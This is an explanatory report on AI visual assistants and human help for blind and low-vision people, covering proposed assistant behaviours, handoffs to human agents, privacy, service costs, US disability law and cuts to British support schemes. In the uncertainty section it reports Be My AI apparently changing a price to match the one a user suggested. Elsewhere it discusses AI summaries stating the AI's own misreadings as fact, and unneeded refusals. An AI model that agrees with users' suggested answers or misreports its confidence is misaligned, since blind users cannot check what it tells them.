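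| Problem | The software's part | The agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding obstacles that matter to a blind walker | Detect small, distant objects | Mark new examples for the software to learn from |
| Locating a caller on a poor connection | Track the phone's position on a 3D map | Ask the caller to move, to check the position |
| Reading digital displays | Improve the picture or read small text | Choose which part to read |
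| Reading curved or angled labels | Flatten and sharpen the text | Have the caller turn the object |
| Anticipating people outside the picture | Predict where they will walk | Mark the direction that matters |
| Seeing more than the camera shows | Widen the view with a special lens or a 3D map | Choose how wide a view the task needs |
| Watching shaky video | Smooth the movement | Set how much smoothing to apply |
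| Seeing fine detail in poor video | Sharpen part of the picture | Choose the part |
| Coping with bad light and dirty lenses | Correct the picture | Approve the correction, or have the caller wipe the lens |
| Describing a busy scene in time | Describe things while the agent reads a map | Decide what the caller needs first |

Standard software isn't enough for identifying obstacles, because it may treat a wall beside the pavement as something to avoid when a cane user may want to follow it. Blind people would have to help define what counts as an obstacle.

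For a poor connection, Yu and colleagues suggest sending the phone's position instead of video. Before the call, someone scans the building to make a 3D map, which the agent's computer stores. During the call, the phone compares what its camera sees with the map and calculates its own position and direction. It can send these as a 4 × 4 grid of numbers:

[ R  t ]
[ 0  1 ]

R is a 3 × 3 block that gives the direction the phone is facing, and t is a column of three numbers that gives its position. The bottom row never changes. At four bytes per number and ten updates a second, sending the whole grid takes about 5 kilobits a second, a tiny fraction of what video needs. The agent's computer can then draw the view from that spot. If the agent asks the caller to turn right and the view on screen turns left, the agent knows something is wrong. But the map won't show a cleaning trolley parked in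 the corridor this morning.

Software that sharpens a blurred label for an agent has to estimate the missing detail, so it could turn an unreadable digit into a clear but wrong one. The agent would read it out confidently, and the caller would think a human had checked it. Yu and colleagues note a similar danger, that correcting the lighting could make the scene look different from what people on the street see. Agents should at least be able to switch back to the original video.

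Most of the ten solutions are proposals. The researchers had built indoor 3D maps with Apple's software and found that locating the camera in real time could help agents. They had also shown professional agents rough prototypes of other tools. They knew of no work on human–AI teamwork for handling poor connections or predicting movement outside the camera's view. Their case for such teamwork in reading text relied on older software that was less than 85% accurate on a standard test, so current multimodal models may have shifted some of that work from the agent to the AI.

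### Nine behaviours for an AI assistant

Human agents can compensate for bad software, but most users of AI tools have no agent on the line. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues list nine behaviours that they think an AI visual assistant should have. They based some on their diary study, some on earlier research and most on both:

| Behaviour | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, factual communication | Call a pizza "pepperoni" but not "delicious-looking" | Both |
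| Adaptive communication | Agree with the user on how much detail to give | Both |
| Working towards a goal | Ask what the user wants to do in the kitchen | Both |
| Guidance on picture quality | Have the user turn a can slowly until a sound plays | Both |
| Comprehensive information | Give a best guess with a warning, instead of leaving things out | Diary study |
| Awareness of context | Switch to hands-free listening while the user eats | Both |
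| Privacy protection | Warn that an address is in the picture | Earlier research |
| Openness about uncertainty | Give a level of confidence in the answer | Both |
| Graceful handoff | Admit a lack of expertise and suggest a specialist | Earlier research |

The researchers proposed these behaviours but didn't build an assistant that has them. They suggest introducing the behaviours through the model's training, the app developer's instructions to the model, and settings that users control.

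Commercial products already offer some of these features. Google's Guided Vision offers guidance on picture quality. Aira's detail settings cover part of adaptive communication, and Aira Verify provides a handoff, although the user has to start it. The features are therefore feasible, but there seems to be no published comparison of how many errors users accept with and without them.

### Uncertainty and useful refusals

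One participant in the diary study wanted the tool to say "I can't be too sure" and then give its best guess. The researchers go further with an example in which an AI that is only moderately confident that some fruit is ripe tells the user to check how soft it is and how it smells. This is better than a percentage alone because it gives the user something to do.

*Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a December news article about a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, reports that the major commercial visual assistive tools don't indicate how reliable each answer is.

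Without such a signal, users try to test the answer themselves. In a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, Be My AI gave a participant the price of a dog bed as $699.90. He asked whether it was $69.99, and the AI then gave the correct price. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had processed the picture again or just repeated the price in his question. Asking it to read out each digit would have been a better test, because the question wouldn't have contained the answer.

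A refusal is more useful if it explains how to get an answer. When photos were poor, Be My AI gave advice such as holding the camera steady or lighting the room well, but the usual problem was that the object was out of focus or partly out of frame. One woman photographed a bottle from many angles and distances and asked the AI how to improve the photo, but never got a clear one. When information was missing or unreadable in the first photo, sending more photos solved the problem in 66% of cases, so more specific directions would probably help a lot.

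Two of the nine behaviours, refusing and giving a best guess with a warning, can conflict. A guess at someone's eye colour does little harm, and one participant in the diary study was annoyed not to get one. A guess at a dose could be dangerous even with a warning, since people may remember the number and forget the caveat. An assistant should probably guess the eye colour and refuse to guess the dose, but the nine behaviours don't include a rule for when to guess and when to refuse.

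### Passing on the conversation

In a bad handoff, the user has to explain everything again. The human helper needs to know what the user is trying to do, which photos they took, and what the AI told them. Aira Verify passes on all the images and messages, which gives the helper most of this information for photo-based requests.

Handing a call from the AI to a volunteer is harder with live video, because the volunteer can see what is in front of the camera now but not the shelf that the user showed the AI a minute ago. Unless the system saves the relevant pictures, the user and volunteer may search the shelf again.

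Sending the helper everything isn't ideal either, because the user has to wait while the helper reads it. In the 27 conversations where users typed or dictated the most, the AI's replies had a median length of 309 words. The longest was 1,383 words, which would take a helper almost six minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

The AI could write a summary, but it might repeat its own mistake as a fact. If it misread a bottle as 200mg, a summary that begins "User has 200mg tablets and wants to know how many to take" would mislead the helper about the detail they most need to check. A safer summary would give the goal in the user's own words, attach the photos, and mark all of the AI's readings as unconfirmed.

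### A human route that is always open

Be My Eyes promised that blind users who contacted Microsoft would always be able to choose a human agent. This matters because users often know from the start that they want a person. Some of the 11 Be My AI users preferred sighted help for medication no matter how clear the AI's answer was, and one preferred a human when traffic cones blocked her path. Making them try the AI first wastes their time and may give them a wrong answer.

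The AI also can't detect everything that makes a question important. A photo of a biscuit looks the same whether or not the person about to eat it has a nut allergy. Users can mention an allergy, but they shouldn't have to disclose it to reach a human.

A button for reaching a person helps only if someone answers. A company that cuts its human agents' hours because AI handles 90% of requests could leave the other 10% waiting longer. Companies that run handoff systems should therefore report how long users wait for a person, as well as the share who ask for one.

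### Consent before a person sees the images

Some people use AI so that no human sees their letters or messy kitchen, and an automatic handoff to a person could take away that privacy. In the diary study, 91 of 551 entries (16.5%) contained sensitive content, such as medical or financial information or people's faces. A system that passed one entry in ten to a person at random would have shown strangers about nine of these, and one that handed off entries based on VisionPal's refusals would probably have shown them more.

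With Aira Verify, the user decides each time whether to send the chat to an interpreter. In the trial with Google, by contrast, testers had to accept a silent interpreter in every session and agree to share their session data with both companies. Those terms may be reasonable for volunteers in a safety trial, but they would be a poor default for someone who wants to read a medical letter in private.

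Aira's customers can accept a human interpreter's help without agreeing to let recordings of their calls train an AI model. Aira shares recordings only from customers who opt in to its Build AI programme, and it leaves out calls that contain personal information or that a third party such as an employer paid for, according to its *Your Build AI Questions—Answered*.

Even when an app clearly asks permission to share a photo, a blind person may not know what else is in it. Before sending a picture of a soup tin to a volunteer, the app could tell the user that there is a letter behind the tin and offer to crop it out. But this only works if the AI notices the letter, and VisionPal was inconsistent about what it treated as sensitive. The user would also need to know that the cooking instructions were still in the cropped photo.

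## What happens to human services as AI takes routine requests

Be My Eyes has far more volunteers than it needs, while Aira's interpreters cost money for every minute they work. If AI takes over routine requests, the volunteers will get even fewer calls, and Aira and whoever pays for it will have to decide how many interpreters are still worth funding.

### Volunteers with nobody to help

Of the 1,428 critical Be My Eyes reviews that Brigham and Kohno analysed, 324 (23%) complained of too few calls. With more than ten million volunteers, by Be My Eyes' own count, this is hardly surprising. Buckley has put the total at well over a million calls a year. Even if it were two million, the average volunteer would get one call every five years. If each call lasted three minutes, the average number of volunteers on a call at any moment would be

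2,000,000 × 3 ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 11.

There are about ten volunteers for every user, so volunteers would not be busy even if AI took no calls. AI could take half of the calls without causing a shortage of volunteers, and if nine in ten volunteers quit, there would still be about one for every user. A shortage is more likely in languages with few volunteers. A volunteer who has not received a call in five years may have deleted the app, or may answer without knowing how to help the user aim the camera.

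Volunteers are unpaid, but the app still costs money to run. According to Double Tap, Microsoft and OpenAI are the first backers of a new Be My Eyes Foundation, meant to ensure that the company never has to charge users for core services. The foundation focuses on free AI tools because Buckley fears that people with lower incomes will get worse ones. That should help keep Be My AI free, but it's less clear how much of the money will support the volunteer service.

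### What a minute with an interpreter costs

Aira's *Consumer Pricing* listed nine monthly plans in 2025. These four cover the range:

| Minutes a month | Customer pays | Price per minute | Full retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $26 | $1.30 | $65 |
| 90 | $132 | $1.47 | $330 |
| 330 | $480 | $1.45 | $1,200 |
| 880 | $1,160 | $1.32 | $2,900 |

Aira covers the other 60% of the retail price for individual customers. Unused minutes expire at the end of the month. Members of the National Federation of the Blind can get cheaper plans.

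In 2017, an average reading call to Aira took 7 minutes 38 seconds, which would cost about $10 on the smallest plan. That plan's 20 minutes is enough for two such calls and part of a third. A customer who uses AI to read their post can save the whole allowance for tasks like finding a departure gate. The claim that AI frees people for harder requests is most convincing here, because the customer's minutes are limited. Volunteers aren't short of time, so using AI to read a soup tin doesn't make it easier to get their help with anything else.

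Aira's prices show no obvious effect of AI so far. Aira froze them for 2025, gave subscribers on its current plans at least 10% more minutes, and said it did not currently plan to raise prices in 2026. An older plan that Aira no longer sells gave heavy users 300 minutes for $199, while the nearest current plan costs $480 for 330 minutes. Aira's price list gives no date for that change, so the higher price isn't evidence that AI made human help more expensive.

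### Who pays for the free calls

Many people use Aira for free because an organisation pays for them. Aira's 2025 list of these organisations includes dozens of airports, universities such as Princeton and Ohio State, and the retailers Target and Wegmans. Some employers pay for their staff, and agencies in several states pay for people they are helping into work. A university buys a licence for unlimited use over a set period, and anyone with the app can call for free within a virtual boundary that Aira draws around the campus.

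With a licence like this, the university doesn't save money right away when students switch to AI. When the licence is up for renewal, an administrator deciding whether to keep it sees a usage report with fewer calls. The remaining calls might be the ones students need most, such as those for help finding an exam room, but a count of calls wouldn't show that.

Organisations are still partnering with Aira. In December 2024, Walmart (2024) announced a pilot that made Aira free in its shops and on its website. Austin-Bergstrom International Airport (2026) began offering free interpreters around the clock in June 2026, well after Aira had added its own AI. However, both sources are announcements of new contracts, and organisations rarely announce when they let a contract lapse.

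Aira made its clearest cut to free help before Be My AI existed. In December 2022, the company limited people without a subscription to one free five-minute call every 48 hours, and job seekers to one 30-minute call a day. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Aira attributed the limits to rising costs and economic uncertainty. It also gave priority at busy times to paying callers and people at partner locations, and would tell other free callers to try again later. Aira said that hiring enough interpreters for every peak was impractical.

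Some of the free help has since changed. An early 2026 version of Aira's subscriptions page lists three free calls of any length for newcomers, the existing daily call for job seekers, and 150 minutes a month for small business owners, paid for by the software company Intuit. It also lists free AI descriptions that a human interpreter can check, but not the five-minute calls. If those calls have gone, a casual user can still have a person check an AI description of a label for free, but can't get free help from a person to find the label.

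### Fewer calls, but a higher cost for each

Aira's interpreters have to be on duty before anyone calls. A service that loses half its calls therefore can't cut half its staff without making people wait longer.

A standard formula for call centres, known as Erlang C, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It assumes that calls arrive at random and that callers wait until someone is free. The table shows how many interpreters a service needs if it wants only about 17% of callers to wait at all:

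| Average number of calls in progress | Interpreters needed | Interpreters per call in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 |

As an illustration, if AI takes 80% of a human service's work, calls in progress fall from ten to two and the staff needed falls from 14 to four. The total bill drops by 71%, but the cost of each remaining minute of calls rises by 43%. Someone has to pay the higher rate, or callers have to wait longer. This effect is smaller for a large service than for a small one.

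Giving interpreters useful work between calls could partly offset the effect. Aira's human checks of AI answers fit well, since each takes about 30 seconds and can wait briefly if a call comes in.

### Help from colleagues at work

At work, the usual human helper is a colleague. In 2024, 57.5% of the screen reader users surveyed by McDonnall and colleagues said their employer used software that they needed for their job but that didn't work with their screen reader. The 126 people affected could name several ways of coping:

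| How they coped | Share |
|---|---|
| A sighted colleague helps | 70.6% |
| The employer changed their tasks so they don't need the software | 34.1% |
| They use a remote sighted assistance app | 24.6% |
| They use different, accessible software | 16.7% |
| Someone wrote custom code to make the screen reader work | 12.7% |

No one bills for a colleague's help, but it takes up the colleague's time, stops when they go on holiday, and doesn't fix the software. Reassigning a trivial task may be fine, but reassignment could hold back someone's career if their manager uses the software.

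AI that reads the screen could relieve many of these colleagues, though not in every workplace. In *Use of Wearable Devices and Generative AI in the Workplace*, McDonnall, Boydstun and Steverson report that two-thirds of participants used generative AI at work in late 2024. Of the 83 who didn't, about 31 (37.4%) said they were restricted from using it, or about one in eight of all respondents. An employer may have good reasons to keep client records away from an AI company, but a blind employee under such a ban still needs another way to read them.

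The share of people using a remote sighted assistance app at work was almost ten percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2021, though some of them may have used only the app's AI tools.

### What US disability law requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) gives many people a right to help, but usually lets the organisation have some say in what kind. The rules differ for governments, businesses and employers:

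| Organisation | What it owes | Weight of the person's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| State or local government | Communication as effective as it is with other people | It must give the person's request "primary consideration" |
| Business open to the public | Effective communication | It should consult the person, but can choose any method that works |
| Employer with 15 or more staff | A reasonable accommodation | It should consider the person's preference, but can choose among effective options |

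"Primary consideration" means that a public body has to honour the disabled person's request unless it can show that another method would be effective, or that meeting the request would fundamentally change its service or impose an undue burden. Businesses and employers have similar exceptions for excessive difficulty or expense. Public bodies and businesses can't charge the disabled person for the help.

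Federal regulations include "qualified readers" among the aids that a public body or business may have to provide, and define a qualified reader as a person who can read effectively, accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary needed. For employers, the ADA lists qualified readers as a possible accommodation. The regulations' list of aids also includes screen reader software, optical readers and "other effective methods". It doesn't mention AI description tools, so it neither approves them as a substitute for a reader nor rules them out.

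Suppose a blind woman asks a county benefits office to have someone read her a notice, and the clerk tells her to use Be My AI. The office would have to show that this was effective for her and for that notice. The regulations require aids to be timely and to protect the person's privacy and independence. AI might do better than a clerk on independence, and perhaps on privacy, since nobody at the next desk would hear her income read out. But it could give her the wrong deadline for an appeal, and she might have no way of knowing. Relying on her phone would also assume that she had one and could photograph the page well enough.

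A sensible office would offer the notice as accessible text, which her screen reader could read word for word. In 2024, the Justice Department adopted a technical standard for state and local government websites and apps. It allows alternatives only if they are at least substantially as accessible and usable, and an AI tool that sometimes gives a made-up number would be unlikely to meet that test.

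Federal health regulators' 2024 anti-discrimination rule lets clinics use machine translation for patients with limited English, but requires a qualified human translator to check it when the text is critical or accuracy is essential. This requirement doesn't cover descriptions for blind people, but a similar one could let an agency use AI for a parking notice while keeping a human reader for a notice about someone's benefits.

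Employers have more freedom. If an AI tool reads an employee's documents accurately enough for the job, the employer can probably choose it over a human reader whom the employee would prefer. A tool that makes mistakes the employee can't catch isn't effective, even if it's cheaper. Employees who can't see the errors will have trouble proving them, so much depends on who has the burden of proof.

### Does AI add to human help or replace it?

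Part of the case for AI is that it can help people who have no human helper now. Someone who lives alone, can't afford Aira and speaks a language with few volunteers may go from no description to a fairly good one. Even a mediocre tool can be a big improvement for them, even if it would be a poor replacement for a human visual interpreter.

So far, though, these tools have reached few of the people who might benefit. The founders of Envision, which makes an AI app and smart glasses, wrote in *All we had, as far as we could* (2026) that products for blind people seem to stop growing at around a million users, even when they are cheap or free. They argue that most blind people have more pressing problems, such as poverty, unemployment and a lack of basic access. Be My Eyes has passed a million users and is still growing, so the limit may not apply to every product, but even a million is a tiny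 share of blind and low-vision people worldwide.

*When Help Makes Things Up* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on AI and accessibility, makes the opposing argument, warning that companies, website owners and governments will be tempted to treat AI as a substitute for slower accessibility work. A company that leaves its forms unlabelled saves money, while each blind customer spends time getting an AI tool to read them and deals with the consequences of any mistake. If 10,000 customers each lose ten minutes, they lose almost 1,700 hours in total, which could be far more than it would have taken to label the forms.

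AI can help a blind or low-vision person who had no human reader, and harm one whose employer uses it as a reason to take their reader away. The harm depends on whether the employee can refuse the substitute. A funding decision that assumes everyone can use a free AI app might also harm human services, though the app's existence alone does not.

### Where human help has already been cut

The most direct evidence that officials are arguing AI can replace human support comes from Access to Work, a British government scheme that pays for support workers and equipment for disabled employees. A claimant named Glasman told a parliamentary committee that, in an initial assessment call, "we were told that AI can replace the existing support worker", according to Camden New Journal's *Disabled people are told AI bots can replace support workers*. She said this would burden the disabled employee, and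 doubted that the technology was reliable enough. Her account of one call doesn't establish that the scheme has a policy of replacing support workers with AI.

Blind people have lost support under the scheme. Emily Davison, a legally blind newspaper reporter, told Big Issue that her support worker hours would fall from 37 a week to eight. A blind psychologist in the National Health Service feared losing her job after a similar decision (Big Issue, *Blind NHS psychologist fears losing job*). RNIB, a British sight loss charity, says some people's awards have been cut at renewal even though their sight, their circumstances and the scheme's rules had not changed.

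None of these three accounts names AI as a cause. The scheme also had a large backlog, and University of Birmingham's *(Why) Is the government cutting Access to Work* cites an application that waited 494 days before anyone started work on it. A department under that much pressure might well cut hours regardless of AI. To test whether AI contributes, researchers could compare the reasons given in decision letters before and after 2023, and check whether people whose work is mostly reading have lost more hours than people who mainly need a guide.

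Commercial services show even less sign of AI replacing human helpers. Aira's 2022 cuts came too early for AI to have caused them, and Be My Eyes has been adding companies such as Tracfone to its Service Directory. But customers might not notice a gradual withdrawal, such as a longer wait for an interpreter or a partner that doesn't renew.

AI services can close too. Envision had about 15,000 paying app subscribers at its peak, and each new one cost more to find than the last. Unless it finds a partner, it will stop developing its products on 31 December 2026 and then start shutting down the app's online features. A free version, limited to features that can run on the user's device, will remain without updates or support. An employer that had replaced a human reader with Envision would soon need another tool or have to pay for a reader again.
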